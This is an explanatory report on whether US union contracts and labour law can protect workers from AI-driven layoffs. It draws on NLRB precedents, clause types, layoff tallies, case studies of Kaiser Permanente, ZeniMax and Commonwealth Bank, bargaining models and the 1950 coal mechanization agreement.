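# Can unions protect workers from AI job losses through collective bargaining, and are their leaders captured by employers?

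## How union contracts work and what they can cover

Collective bargaining is negotiation between a trade union and one or more employers that ends in a binding contract on pay and working conditions. In the US private sector it is based on the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which a federal agency, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), enforces. Employers now buy software that answers customers' calls, writes code and drafts text. People in and around the labour movement disagree about what a contract can do against displacement, meaning the loss of a job, or of paid work within it, because a machine or program now does the task. Some say contracts keep people in work, while others say they only set what employers must pay to cut jobs. A third group blames union leaders, whom it considers too slow, too poorly informed or too close to employers to fight. The disagreement is largely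 about what American law lets a union demand, and when.

### The contract cycle

A union wins the right to bargain for a defined group of jobs, called the "bargaining unit", when most of the workers who vote in that group choose it, usually in an election that the Board runs. It then represents everyone in the unit, members or not. Its negotiators, typically officers and paid staff alongside a committee of members, trade proposals with management over weeks or months. The law requires both sides to bargain in good faith, which means meeting and taking each other's proposals seriously, but neither side has to agree to anything. If the talks fail, the workers can strike and the employer can lock them out. Once the two sides reach a real deadlock, called an "impasse", the employer can impose its final offer.

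If the talks succeed, the members usually hold a ratification vote to accept or reject the deal. Federal law does not require one, so the power of the rank and file (the ordinary members, as opposed to officers and staff) over a contract depends on each union's own rules. Most contracts run for several years, often three, and then the two sides negotiate again.

A union may propose AI clauses and then settle without them, as happened recently in Canada, where the bargaining system is broadly similar. *Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?* (Phan Nay, 2026) describes talks that the faculty and staff union at the British Columbia Institute of Technology opened in October 2025. The union proposed adding AI to the contract's existing language on technological change, creating a joint committee on the technology, and requiring the college to disclose AI surveillance and have a person review any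 hiring or disciplinary decision made by AI. Chris Hudson, the college's vice-president for people, replied that AI was changing too fast for anyone to agree on wording. The union's president, Colin Jones, was not persuaded, but AI was not a top priority that year and the union would not hold up a settlement over it. The two sides ratified a deal in May without the clauses. Hudson said things might be different in "three or four or five years".

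Once a contract is in force, three of its standard parts matter most for technology:

- Grievance arbitration is the procedure by which a neutral outsider decides whether a contract has been broken and what the remedy is. A worker or union representative files a complaint, managers at one or more levels answer it, and if they cannot settle it an arbitrator whom both sides accept hears the case. Courts rarely overturn the result.
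- A no-strike clause is the union's promise not to strike while the contract runs, usually in return for arbitration.
- A management-rights clause leaves listed decisions to the employer alone. The list often includes methods of work and equipment.

An arbitrator interprets the contract and cannot add a protection that the negotiators failed to win. The agreed terms hold until the contract expires, and the employer cannot change them on its own, even in the workers' favour. In February, the NLRB (2026) ruled that GE Appliances had broken the law by raising certain employees' contractual pay without the union's consent.

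### Which technology decisions an employer must bargain over

The Act requires bargaining over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment", which lawyers call mandatory subjects. The Supreme Court has based two rules on that phrase. An employer may not make a change on a mandatory subject until it has bargained to agreement or impasse. Either side may press a demand to the point of deadlock or a strike only if the subject is mandatory, though the parties are free to agree on other subjects. Whether a decision to automate is a mandatory subject therefore determines whether the employer must bargain before acting and whether the union may strike for a limit on it.

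In *Fibreboard Paper Products v. NLRB* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer should have bargained with its union before dismissing its maintenance workers and hiring a contractor to do the same work in the same plant more cheaply. The company had replaced one set of workers with another to save on labour, without changing its basic operation or investing capital, and the Court considered labour costs well suited to bargaining. It also upheld an order to give the workers their jobs back with back pay. Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the result but wanted the holding kept narrow. He wrote that some decisions, including investment in labour-saving machinery, lie "at the core of entrepreneurial control" and carry no duty to bargain.

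*First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981) moved the law towards Stewart's view. A cleaning company had stopped working for a nursing home after a dispute over its fee and dismissed the staff who worked there. The Court held that the company did not have to bargain over the decision to leave. It reasoned that when a decision about the scope or direction of the business costs people their jobs, the employer must bargain over it only if the benefit to labour relations outweighs the burden on the employer. It noted that the union had no power over the fee dispute. The company did have to bargain over the consequences, "in a meaningful manner and at a meaningful time". This is called effects bargaining, and it covers matters such as severance pay when the decision itself is the employer's to make.

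In a footnote, the Court declined to say how its test would apply to automation, leaving that to the facts of each case. Forty-five years later, it is still plausible for employers to cite Stewart on machinery and for unions to cite *Fibreboard* on replacing workers. The closest detailed guidance is the Board's 1991 decision in *Dubuque Packing*, on moving work from one plant to another. Under the Board's test, an employer does not have to bargain over such a move if it shows that labour costs played no part in the decision, or that the union could not have offered concessions large enough to change it.

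### When the contract has already given the right away

Even where the law requires bargaining, a union may have waived its right to bargain by agreeing to a management-rights clause. The National Labor Relations Board has reversed its position on how clear such a waiver must be twice in seven years.

For decades the Board required a "clear and unmistakable" waiver from the union before an employer could act alone. In 2019, in *MV Transportation*, it adopted a looser test called contract coverage. The law firm Duane Morris says this test lets an employer do so if its action falls within the "compass or scope" of contract language that allows it. The NLRB stressed in its announcement, *Board Adopts Contract Coverage Standard*, that several federal appeals courts had rejected the older test. Lauren McFerran, the dissenting member, called the ruling a "grave threat" to bargaining and warned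 that it created a "powerful incentive" for employers to insist on broad management clauses, according to FreightWaves' *Federal labor board ruling seen as win for LTL employers*.

In December 2024 the Board, by then chaired by McFerran, restored the old test in *Endurance Environmental Solutions*. A waste company had put cameras and other monitoring devices in its trucks without bargaining, relying on a clause that let it "implement changes in equipment". Faegre Drinker (2024), another law firm, reports that the Board found those words not specific enough to waive the union's right to bargain. According to the NLRB's *Board Returns to ‘Clear and Unmistakable Waiver’ Standard*, an employer must bargain over changes to pay and working conditions unless the union has expressly given up its right to do so.

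The Board may overrule *Endurance*. After President Trump dismissed a Board member, Gwynne Wilcox, the Board went 345 days without enough members to decide cases, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *After a year without a quorum*. It regained a quorum in January 2026, and in August the Senate confirmed a third Republican, which mattered because the Board by tradition overrules a precedent only with three votes. *A New NLRB Majority*, a forecast published that month by the law firm Taft, lists *Endurance* among the decisions most likely to fall and predicts that *MV Transportation* will return, but only when a suitable case arrives, over one to two years. The first reversal, in September, concerned workers' outbursts and left *Endurance* in place, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*.

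The ruling is weaker in practice than its status suggests, though. Employers who lose before the Board can appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington, one of the courts that have rejected the waiver test. Jackson Lewis' *Uphill Battle for Employer Unilateral Changes*, written for employers, points to this kind of difficulty in enforcing the ruling. It also advises employers to write detailed and comprehensive management-rights clauses, and a union negotiator who reads one too quickly can give up a good deal.

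### An example: replacing a call centre with software

Suppose a firm has 300 workers in a unionised call centre and two years left on its union contract. It plans to license software that handles routine calls, keep 60 workers for the difficult ones and dismiss the rest.

Whether a firm can replace workers with technology depends first on its union contract. If the contract bars layoffs caused by technology, the firm cannot make them before the contract expires without the union's consent, and an arbitrator can order it to stop or to pay. If the management-rights clause expressly allows the firm to automate calls and cut staff, it can do so without bargaining over the decision. If the clause has only a phrase like "changes in equipment", the firm's duty to bargain depends on which test the Board applies at the time. Under *Endurance*, the phrase does not waive the union's right to bargain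 over dismissals. Under *MV Transportation*, the firm could argue that the phrase covers new software because it is new equipment.

If the contract doesn't settle the matter, the firm has to bargain over the decision only if replacing the staff counts as a mandatory subject. The union would argue that, as in *Fibreboard*, the firm is doing the same work for the same customers and has merely found a cheaper way to answer their calls. The firm would argue that it has invested in machinery. The union's case looks stronger if the firm rents the software from a vendor for a fee per call, because this takes little capital and resembles contracting out, and weaker if the firm is rebuilding its whole service around its own system.

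If the union wins that argument, the firm must explain its plan, hand over relevant information and consider alternatives, such as shrinking the workforce through retirements. It need not accept any of them, and if talks reach an impasse, it can go ahead with its plan. The union has probably promised not to strike. It gets time, information and a chance to change the firm's mind by offering a concession, but it cannot veto the plan.

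The union can bargain over the effects in any case, unless the contract already covers them. These include notice, severance, the order of layoffs, retraining, and transfers into the 60 remaining jobs. It can also bargain over many changes for the workers who stay, for instance if the new system records and scores their calls, much like the cameras in *Endurance*. The penalty for skipping effects bargaining is small. The Board usually orders the employer to give each dismissed worker at least about two weeks' pay.

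Penalties are also weak for employers that refuse to bargain. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Board Declines Strengthening Refusal-to-Bargain Remedies* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Board declined to make employers compensate workers for unlawfully refusing to bargain while contesting a union's election win. An employer could install AI software in a newly organised call centre before the workers there have their first contract.

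Employers and unions can agree to much more than a union can insist on, and some have. Workers at ZeniMax, a video game company owned by Microsoft, have a contract that requires management to notify the union and negotiate before deploying new AI tools, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning*. Phan Nay found that employers must consult a film technicians' union in British Columbia before putting an AI tool into use. Clauses like these create a clear contractual duty where the legal duty is doubtful, but a duty to negotiate or consult doesn't guarantee that anyone keeps a job.

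### How many workers have a contract

Few of the workers most exposed to AI have a union contract. Unions represented 11.2% of American wage and salary workers in 2025, or 16.5 million people, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members — 2025* (2026). That figure includes non-members whose jobs a union contract covers. The rate was 36.4% in government and 6.8% in the private sector.

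| Group of workers, 2025 | Share with union representation |
|---|---|
| Education, training and library occupations | 35.9% |
| Transportation and warehousing | 14.9% |
| Motion pictures and sound recording | 12.8% |
| Telecommunications | 10.9% |
| Office and administrative support occupations | 9.9% |
| Computer and mathematical occupations | 4.4% |
| Insurance | 1.8% |
| Finance, excluding insurance | 1.1% |

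These are survey estimates, and a government shutdown cancelled the October 2025 round, so small year-to-year changes mean little. The order of the groups is clear. An employer with no union can install AI software and lay off staff without bargaining. Its main federal obligation is to give 60 days' notice of a large layoff.

### What the layoff counts show

Nobody has a direct count of jobs lost to AI. The most quoted figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs and tallies the layoffs employers announce and the reasons they give. The firm's own release, *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), puts all announced cuts at 692,510 for the first eleven months of 2026, down 41% on the year before. Employers named AI for 142,393 of these, about 21%, and for 214,218 since 2023, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000,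 the highest monthly total since May* (2026). The monthly AI figure varies widely. It was a record 38,579 in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. Insurers and makers of consumer goods drove the November rise, and insurance is close to the bottom of the table above.

Goldman Sachs keeps a separate tally, which reached 208,000 layoffs from May 2023 to October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that such a tally leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink because nobody replaces the people who leave. In June, Goldman modelled a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries AI affects.

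The counts may also be too high, because employers have reasons to blame AI for job cuts they make for more ordinary reasons. Axios reports that companies use AI as a pretext for layoffs that will please Wall Street. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) cites Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-data firm Lightcast, who said that talk of AI replacing workers en masse does not match the labour data. The article adds that an AI plan that does not specify the work it redesigns looks much like cost cutting. None of this proves bad faith in a particular case. Lichtenberg quotes another explanation from Andy Challenger, of the firm that keeps the count, who said that whether or not AI is replacing individual jobs, "the money for those roles is" going to it.

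If a firm dismisses its call-centre staff mainly to save on wages and uses the software as an excuse, the decision looks more like the one in *Fibreboard* than like a change of business, and the firm has a harder time refusing to bargain with the union over it.

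## The case that bargaining protects workers

Most people who believe that contracts protect workers from AI would agree that American law gives unions little to work with, but they argue that unions keep winning terms anyway and that hardly anyone else is winning any. Jon Schleuss, president of the journalists' union NewsGuild-CWA, told Axios that the only meaningful limits on AI at work come from "the bargaining table". His union has between 85 and 90 contracts with explicit AI provisions. Lauren McFerran, who chaired the NLRB when it decided *Endurance* and now leads the Tech Institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, calls federal progress "baby steps".

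The argument is that an employer can use the same language model to draft answers for a call-centre worker to check or to answer callers directly, and will probably choose whichever is cheaper unless someone else has a say. *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, by Margaret Poydock and Samantha Sanders, makes the case for giving workers that say. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that unions partly fund, published it with the Tech Institute in November 2026. Poydock and Sanders argue that workers know best how AI affects their jobs and need "countervailing power" to act on that knowledge, and that unions have already used contracts to win limits on surveillance and protection from displacement.

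Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* argues that strong worker rights push firms towards AI that complements skills instead of replacing them, and that firms and customers benefit too. Its case study is Deutsche Telekom, a German company. German workers have codetermination, a legal right to a say in company decisions that American unions lack, so the example is better evidence for changing the law than for relying on American contracts.

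These advocates all think workers need laws as well as contracts. Poydock and Sanders want Congress to pass the PRO Act, a bill that would make it easier to form unions and bargain. McFerran's institute backs separate bills on surveillance and on automated management. The AFL-CIO's president, Liz Shuler, wants heavy legal penalties for misusing AI, according to People's World's *AFL-CIO’s Shuler*.

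### What each type of clause does, and how it fails

Most AI clauses in union contracts adapt older clauses on technology. Kresge (2020) collected examples, several from the 1940s, in *Union Collective Bargaining Agreement Strategies in Response to Technology*, written for the Labor Center at the University of California, Berkeley. Some early contracts let the union block a machine altogether. Unions have also won advance warning, information, a say in the rollout, and some security for affected workers. The call centre from the previous section, where a firm with 300 workers wants to keep 60, helps show how much these terms protect workers.

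The most common right is advance notice. UNITE HERE, the hotel workers' union, negotiated 165 days' warning of new technology at Marriott. A 2016 contract at Vassar College requires management's letter to cover points such as the likely effect on jobs, the number of people the new system will need and the timetable. In the call centre, five months' warning would let the union ask for the vendor's figures, look for transfers and organise its members, but it would not stop the dismissals. Notice also depends on managers recognising that a technology is new. Microsoft has added AI features to almost all its products (Insurance Journal, 2023), and a manager who installs an update to a familiar program may see nothing to announce.

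A duty to bargain gives the union more influence, because managers have to answer its proposals. But if the clause covers only the effects of new software, talks start after the firm has chosen it. The firm can still go ahead if talks reach an impasse, unless the clause requires the union's consent or sends the dispute to an arbitrator. Arbitration can work. After unionised reporters at Politico used it to challenge AI tools that management had introduced without their union's permission, management dismantled the tools.

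A ban on layoffs caused by AI could keep all 300 people employed until the contract expired, but the union and the firm would probably disagree about the cause of any layoffs. The firm could install the software in March, report falling demand in September and dismiss 240 people for lack of work. The union would then have to persuade an arbitrator that the software was the real reason, relying mostly on records that the firm holds. A ban on all layoffs avoids this dispute, but it costs the employer more and is harder to win. Another option is to bargain over the use of the technology itself, as dockworkers, actors and writers have done.

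Under an attrition-only clause, the employer may shrink the workforce only as people retire or quit. Its value depends on how fast they leave. If a tenth of the call centre's staff go each year, the 300 become 270, then 243, then 219 at the end of a three-year contract, and the firm takes about 15 years to reach 60. If 30% go each year, which is not unusual in call centres, it reaches 60 in the fifth year. An employer can also make the job worse so that people quit sooner. The clause protects current staff but not the people who would have been hired after them.

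Unions negotiate retraining and severance clauses on the assumption that the job will go. Retraining helps if there is a vacancy afterwards, but the call centre has 60 places for 300 people. Severance is easier to enforce, because an arbitrator only has to check whether the firm paid, but it replaces only some income and saves no jobs.

Human-review clauses require a person to check the software's decisions. In a call centre, such a clause could stop the firm from disciplining someone solely on an automated score. It preserves jobs only if the checking takes real work. If the clause is loosely written, a supervisor can satisfy it by approving several hundred decisions in an afternoon.

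Joint technology committees bring union and management representatives together to review plans. Kresge describes many that can only advise. Others include a neutral member or let the union take a deadlock to arbitration, and some contracts allow new technology only on trial and base the final decision on the results. When Xerox proposed contracting out some departments, its union asked for a joint committee to study ways of keeping the work in-house, and the two sides continued the process after that dispute. A committee with no power over the decision is easier to get, but it can occupy a union's best people while management buys the software. Some cooperative wording may also help the employer. A 2012 Machinists' contract commits both sides to "seeking out new technologies to achieve maximum efficiency", with the aim of preserving jobs in the long run, and a company could cite that clause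 against a union that objects to a machine.

### Counting the clauses

The Berkeley Labor Center also keeps an inventory of technology provisions from more than 175 agreements, which its researchers found by reviewing over 500. Negotiators can copy wording from it, and it shows that employers have signed a wide range of terms. About a third of the reviewed agreements had such provisions, but that share can't be applied to American contracts as a whole. Nobody has comprehensive data on how many union members are covered by contracts with these provisions, according to Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026). Neither the inventory nor the NewsGuild's count of 85 to 90 contracts shows whether anyone has enforced the provisions or kept a job because of them.

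Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, a political scientist at Columbia University, surveyed 1,634 union members for Equitable Growth in January and February 2025 through the polling firm YouGov. The survey listed six provisions on electronic monitoring and automated tracking, and about 38% of members said their contract had at least one. The most common was notice before the employer brings in such tools, at 23%, followed by an explanation of how it will use the data, at 18%. Most of those who reported any provision reported only one or two.

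The other 62% were mostly members who did not know what their contract contained, who made up 42% of the whole sample. Only about a fifth of the sample said their contract had no such provision, so Hertel-Fernandez puts it too strongly in writing that a majority "report lacking" these provisions. The true figure for coverage could be well above 38%, or below it if members were guessing. There is some sign of guessing, because members with contracts from 2021 or earlier were more likely to report a provision (51%) than those with contracts from 2024 or 2025 (36%), which is odd for a technology that has spread so quickly. Hertel-Fernandez doubts that members simply know older contracts better, because the pattern differs between provisions.

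Members who reported a provision were also more likely to say that they understood the tracking tools and had a say over technology at work, though Hertel-Fernandez calls this a correlation. The survey has a bigger limitation for the question of job losses: none of the six provisions concerns layoffs, so a contract with all six could still allow the employer to replace every worker it tracks.

### Kaiser Permanente: a say over AI, and an older promise about jobs

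The most ambitious American agreement on AI so far is at Kaiser Permanente, a non-profit health insurer and hospital operator with more than 240,000 employees, about 62,000 of them represented by the Alliance of Health Care Unions. Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026) observed the talks with both sides' permission and describe them in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*. Kochan had presented ideas on worker involvement to both sides beforehand, and Kaiser and the unions could comment on a draft, which is a reason to discount the word "landmark" a little. The paper is still frank about the disagreements.

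Seventeen representatives from each side met six times between May and August 2025, for two or three days at a time. They argued most about when to involve workers. The unions wanted involvement from "inception", meaning when someone first defines the problem that a tool might solve. Some managers thought the earliest realistic point was the planning of the rollout, after the tool has been chosen. One manager objected that a contractual promise of involvement at inception would be hard to define and could lead to many grievances. The objection is reasonable, but a union wants the word in the contract so that it can file a grievance when management ignores it. The unions also asked repeatedly for a list of the AI tools already in use. Managers replied that compiling one might not be feasible, partly because Kaiser's regions and units buy their own technology. If so, Kaiser would also struggle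 to give reliable notice of new tools.

The word "inception" does not appear in Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions' *AI and Technology* (2025), the text they agreed that August. It has these main parts:

- A preamble provides that AI will complement professional judgment, with "human evaluation and the ability to intervene, as appropriate". Employee input "will be incorporated" into a process that "may include" stages from identifying the problem to evaluating the result.
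- A task force of five union and five management members discusses projects that affect two or more of Kaiser's regional markets. It can share information, identify training needs and make recommendations. It has no power to stop a purchase.
- Kaiser's existing teams of frontline staff and managers, of which there are more than 3,500, get training and a better project database so that they can propose uses for AI.
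- Kaiser must inform the union, "per local practice", of new AI for monitoring productivity or performance. Disputes about this go through the local union contracts only.

Kochan and colleagues conclude that the preamble sets no clear, enforceable guardrails and that the agreement leaves the hard questions to the task force. In September 2026, MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* reported that Kaiser was upgrading the project database. It is too early to know whether the task force has changed any decision.

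The AI article contains no new promise about layoffs because Kaiser's unions already had one. Early in the labour-management partnership that began in 1997, the two sides negotiated an employment and income security agreement that protects workers against layoffs during restructuring or technological change. Kochan and colleagues say it proved especially helpful when Kaiser invested in electronic medical records, and it is still in force. They think it explains why the AI group hardly discussed job security. This is good evidence for the optimists, because a contract clause has lasted through one large wave of new technology. But the protection comes from a general job guarantee that predates generative AI by more than two decades, and the AI article adds consultation to it. Workers with such a guarantee also have less reason to resist AI than most people in the call centre.

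The partnership then nearly broke down over pay. Alliance unions struck for five days in October 2025. The largest strike after that lasted four weeks by Kochan and colleagues' count, but *Alliance union agreements ratified* (Holmes and Peasnall, 2026), a message from two Kaiser executives to staff, put it at five weeks. Kaiser stopped bargaining nationally and settled with the local unions one by one, which produced 52 ratified agreements by April 2026. The AI terms survived, but their new position matters for enforcement. OFNHP (2026), one of the local unions, told its members that pay, benefits and working conditions would move into local contracts, where the union could enforce them through grievances. "Permissive" subjects, which an employer has no legal duty to bargain over, would go into a separate Partnership Addendum, including the commitment on AI. The notice of monitoring tools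 may be an exception, since the parties had agreed to settle disputes about it under the local contracts.

### ZeniMax: bargaining over the effects

Quality-assurance testers at ZeniMax, which makes *Fallout* and *The Elder Scrolls*, formed Microsoft's first video game union in January 2023. The Communications Workers of America (CWA) bargained for the more than 300 workers it covered in Maryland and Texas, and that December the CWA and Microsoft agreed on an article about AI. The article became part of the full contract (CWA District 2-13, *Video Game Workers Reach Historic Tentative Agreement with Microsoft*), which members ratified in June 2025 after more than two years of talks (Speed Matters, *ZeniMax Workers United-CWA members ratify historic first contract*).

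Axios describes Microsoft's agreement with the CWA as requiring that AI support workers, not replace them, and that the parties negotiate before any new AI tool is introduced. The wording quoted in Insurance Journal is weaker. It sets a "goal" that technology should "benefit rather than harm workers". Microsoft must inform the union whenever AI or automation "may impact work performed" by its members and, if the union asks, negotiate over the impact on employees. This is effects bargaining, but the duty begins earlier than the law requires. Bloomberg Law reported that the union can enforce the terms through grievances, mediation and arbitration, and CWA's president, Claude Cummings Jr., said that Microsoft "is bound to follow through". An arbitrator could certainly order Microsoft to give notice and negotiate, but seems much less likely to overturn a layoff because the company failed to meet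 a goal.

The contract was first tested within weeks, when Microsoft laid off 9,100 people across the company in July 2025. The testers lost 105 colleagues (75 employees and 30 contractors), about a third of the group. The games site Aftermath's *Months After Microsoft Layoffs, Zenimax Unions Never Stopped Fighting For Impacted Workers* reports that under the contract Microsoft had to keep the laid-off workers on for 60 days while the union bargained. Federal law may have required some of that notice anyway if the layoffs were large enough. Microsoft also paid severance based on the higher wages the union had won, and the union got better severance for contractors. Microsoft conceded little on severance or rehiring for full-time employees. Aubrey Litchfield, a tester who lost her job, valued the extra pay but said the company is "going to do what it wants to do in the end".

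A second ZeniMax union, which covers the developers of *The Elder Scrolls Online* and had no contract yet, did better in some respects. Its members' 60 days began only when the union signed a memorandum about the layoffs in mid-August. The union doubled minimum severance to eight weeks. It also secured 18 months of recall rights for people on a cancelled game, which give them a chance at their old jobs if those jobs reopen. Most of the jobs the union can claim to have saved are among the 25 transfers Microsoft offered. More than 200 people at the studio still lost their jobs.

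Microsoft cut another 124 testers in 2026, according to CWA District 2-13's *CWA/ZeniMax QA Effects Bargaining Update* (2026). Together, the two rounds of cuts equal about 70% of the testers employed before the first round. At the July talks, Microsoft's negotiator said the contract did not require the company to provide the information the union wanted. The union replied that the duty exists apart from the contract. A week later, in talks covering other ZeniMax units, the union asked for reinstatement to full-time work, and CWA District 2-13 reported that the company would consider only short-term arrangements. CWA has also filed charges with the NLRB. According to Aftermath's *Unions File Unfair Labor Complaints Against Microsoft*, it alleges that where the two sides were still negotiating a contract, Microsoft had to bargain over the decision to cut jobs as well as its effects. The Board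 has a large backlog, so a ruling may take a long time.

Neither the union's updates nor Aftermath's reports attribute these layoffs to AI, so the layoffs do not show that the AI article failed. They do show that an AI clause offers little protection when the employer cuts the same jobs for another stated reason. CWA gives the best answer, which is that union members at least get to bargain over severance, internal transfers and recall. Non-union staff usually have to take what the company offers.

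### Commonwealth Bank: 45 jobs that came back

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after installing an AI "voice bot" to sort incoming calls. The Finance Sector Union brought a dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's national workplace tribunal. In August the bank reversed its decision, saying its initial assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" (Crozier, 2025, *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*). Affected staff could keep their jobs, move to another role or take a voluntary exit.

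The bank's reversal is the clearest case here of a union getting back jobs that an employer had said AI would replace, but the reason for it limits what other unions can learn from it. According to Finance Sector Union material for members, the bank claimed that the bot had cut calls by 2,000 a week but never produced evidence. In *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*, the union said calls were rising, and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. Australian law treats a redundancy as genuine only if the employer no longer needs anyone to do the job and has consulted as its agreement requires, so the union's claim that the work remained was strong. The bank backed down before the tribunal ruled. The union won mainly by showing that the software did not yet do the work. If the bot had handled the calls well, the union would have lost its best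 argument, and AI systems have improved a good deal since August 2025.

The bank has kept cutting jobs. In February 2026 it announced 300 job losses and a retraining programme. The Finance Sector Union welcomed the programme but wanted it written into the next agreement, "not left to management discretion". iTnews' *CBA to cut 176 technology and engineering roles* reported more cuts in July, when the bank denied that the work was going overseas, and Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026) reported others in September. It is unclear how many of these cuts are related to AI. By November a parliamentary committee was questioning the heads of Australia's four biggest banks about thousands of AI and offshoring job cuts, according to The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026).

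The union has been unable to get its win written into a new agreement. Talks began in February 2026, and the old agreement passed its nominal expiry date at the end of June. The Finance Sector Union told members in *CBA doesn’t care about your job security* that the bank is refusing additional protections against AI and any new commitment on job security. Capital Brief also reported that the talks had stalled over AI.

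The union at the British Columbia Institute of Technology chose not to hold up its settlement over AI, and it also came away without a clause. Equitable Growth's survey suggests that this choice matters. Members were about 7 percentage points more likely to report a clause on tracking technology if their union had prepared to strike during its last negotiations or had invited members into the bargaining sessions. The gap remained after Hertel-Fernandez controlled for industry, union and members' backgrounds, though he does not claim that strike preparations caused it.

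## The case that bargaining only sets the price of job losses

Many economists think, roughly, that a union can win a share of what a machine saves and can delay its arrival, sometimes by many years. It can rarely keep the jobs once the machine does the work well for much less than the workers cost. This view is compatible with everything the unions report about Kaiser Permanente, ZeniMax and Commonwealth Bank. Freeman (2021) reaches a similar judgement in *A Useful and Remunerative Job*, a history of five groups of New York workers, including printers and longshoremen, from the mid-1950s to the late 1960s. Their unions protected members' jobs with some success but did less well at preserving blue-collar jobs for the next generation.

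### Who decides how many people work

Economists mostly describe union bargaining with one of two models. In the right-to-manage model, the union and the firm bargain over the wage, w, and the firm alone then decides how many people to employ. It hires until R′(L), the revenue added by the last of its L workers, equals w. If a machine can do one worker's job for c a year, the firm installs it whenever c is below w and saves w − c. A union that wins a raise therefore also increases the saving from replacing its members. An American union that has signed a broad management-rights clause is in roughly this position.

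In the efficient-bargaining model, a firm and its union settle the wage and the number of jobs together. If a is what a worker could earn elsewhere, the firm and its workers have R(L) − aL to share, which is largest when R′(L) = a. Because a is lower than the union wage, the firm employs more people than it would choose on its own at that wage. The union therefore needs a way to hold the firm to the agreed number, such as a minimum crew size or a ban on layoffs.

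Suppose a worker costs $100,000 a year and could earn $70,000 elsewhere. If the machine costs $80,000, replacing the worker would save the firm $20,000 and cost the worker $30,000. Both do better if the worker stays at a wage between $70,000 and $80,000. If the machine costs $60,000, no wage leaves both better off than replacement. The firm saves $40,000 by replacing the worker, enough to cover the $30,000 loss, and the two sides can only negotiate a payment between those amounts. So even in the model more favorable to unions, the job survives only if the machine costs more than the worker could earn elsewhere. Economists still disagree about which model fits real contracts better.

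The price of the machine also limits the wage a union can win while the jobs last. A firm that is free to buy the machine will not pay more than c for the work in the long run, so a simple formula for the wage is w = a + β(c − a), where β is the union's bargaining strength on a scale from 0 to 1. With a at $70,000 and β at one half, the formula gives a wage of $85,000 if the machine costs $100,000, and $75,000 if it costs $80,000. A strike also puts less pressure on the firm, because the machine keeps working.

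A contractual right to block the machine, by contrast, becomes more valuable as the machine gets cheaper, because each year of delay costs the firm more and it should be willing to pay more for the union's consent. But the union has to win that right again whenever the contract runs out, and by then the firm may be able to outlast a strike.

### What a no-layoff promise costs the employer

Suppose 100 workers cost a firm $10m a year and machines could do all their work for $6m. The firm has promised in its contract to cut staff only by attrition, and 10% of those who remain go each year. If the firm installs all the machines at once, it has to pay for the machines and the staff together. After t years its annual cost, in millions of dollars, is

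6 + 10 × 0.9^t

The cost starts at $16m and takes about 8.7 years to fall below the old payroll. Ignoring interest, the firm breaks even only after about 21 years, because it must first recover the extra spending from those early years. Few managers would buy on those terms, so the promise gives the staff real protection.

If the machines cost $2m, and the clause and the rate at which people leave stay the same, the annual cost falls below the old payroll after about 2.1 years and the firm recovers its extra spending in a little over four. A clause that a union negotiated when the machines cost $6m could therefore go from strong protection to weak protection by the next round of talks if the price falls.

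The firm does better if it can add machines one at a time. If it buys one only when a worker leaves, its annual cost after t years is $(6 + 4 × 0.9^t)m, which never exceeds the old payroll of $10m. The promise then only delays the saving. In either case, about 35 of the 100 workers are left after ten years.

### Coal, 1950

The United Mine Workers deliberately chose a smaller workforce. As customers switched from coal to oil, its president, John L. Lewis, signed a national agreement in 1950 with the Bituminous Coal Operators' Association, which the large companies had just formed. The understanding behind it, according to David (2024) in *Mechanization Agreement*, was that the union would not resist machinery and its members would get a share of the proceeds. Lewis expected marginal mines to close and the remaining miners to earn more.

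They did earn more. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1973), the daily pay of underground motormen in the Appalachian mines rose from $14.94 in March 1950 to $24.44 in April 1959. Operators also paid a royalty into a welfare fund for pensions and hospital care. The royalty rose from 20 to 30 cents a ton in 1950 and to 40 cents in 1952. Basing it on tonnage made sense for a union that expected to lose members, since a payroll contribution would have shrunk with the workforce.

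The employment figures come from the National Mining Association's *Growth of the Bituminous Coal Mining Industry in the United States* (2016), which reproduces a government series.

| Year | Miners | Output (million tons) | Tons per miner per day | Average price per ton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 415,582 | 516 | 6.77 | $4.84 |
| 1960 | 169,400 | 416 | 12.83 | $4.69 |
| 1969 | 124,532 | 561 | 19.90 | $4.99 |

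Nearly 60% of the jobs disappeared between 1950 and 1960. At 1950 levels of output per miner, the smaller tonnage of 1960 would still have needed about 334,000 people, so falling sales account for roughly a third of the lost jobs and higher output per miner for the other two thirds. In the 1960s sales recovered and output rose by 35%, but employment fell by another 26%.

The agreement was not responsible for all of these losses. Machines already loaded 69% of underground coal in 1950, up from 31% in 1939, and strip mining, which needs far fewer people per ton, was spreading. If the union had fought the machines, coal would have become more expensive and might have lost more customers to oil. Nobody knows how many jobs resistance would have saved, or for how long.

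The payment for those jobs was also less secure than it looked. The welfare fund's income fell when production did. Its trustees tightened the eligibility rules in 1960 and cut the monthly pension from $100 to $75 in 1961. They did not restore the full amount until October 1965. Miners had no general pay rise between 1959 and 1964.

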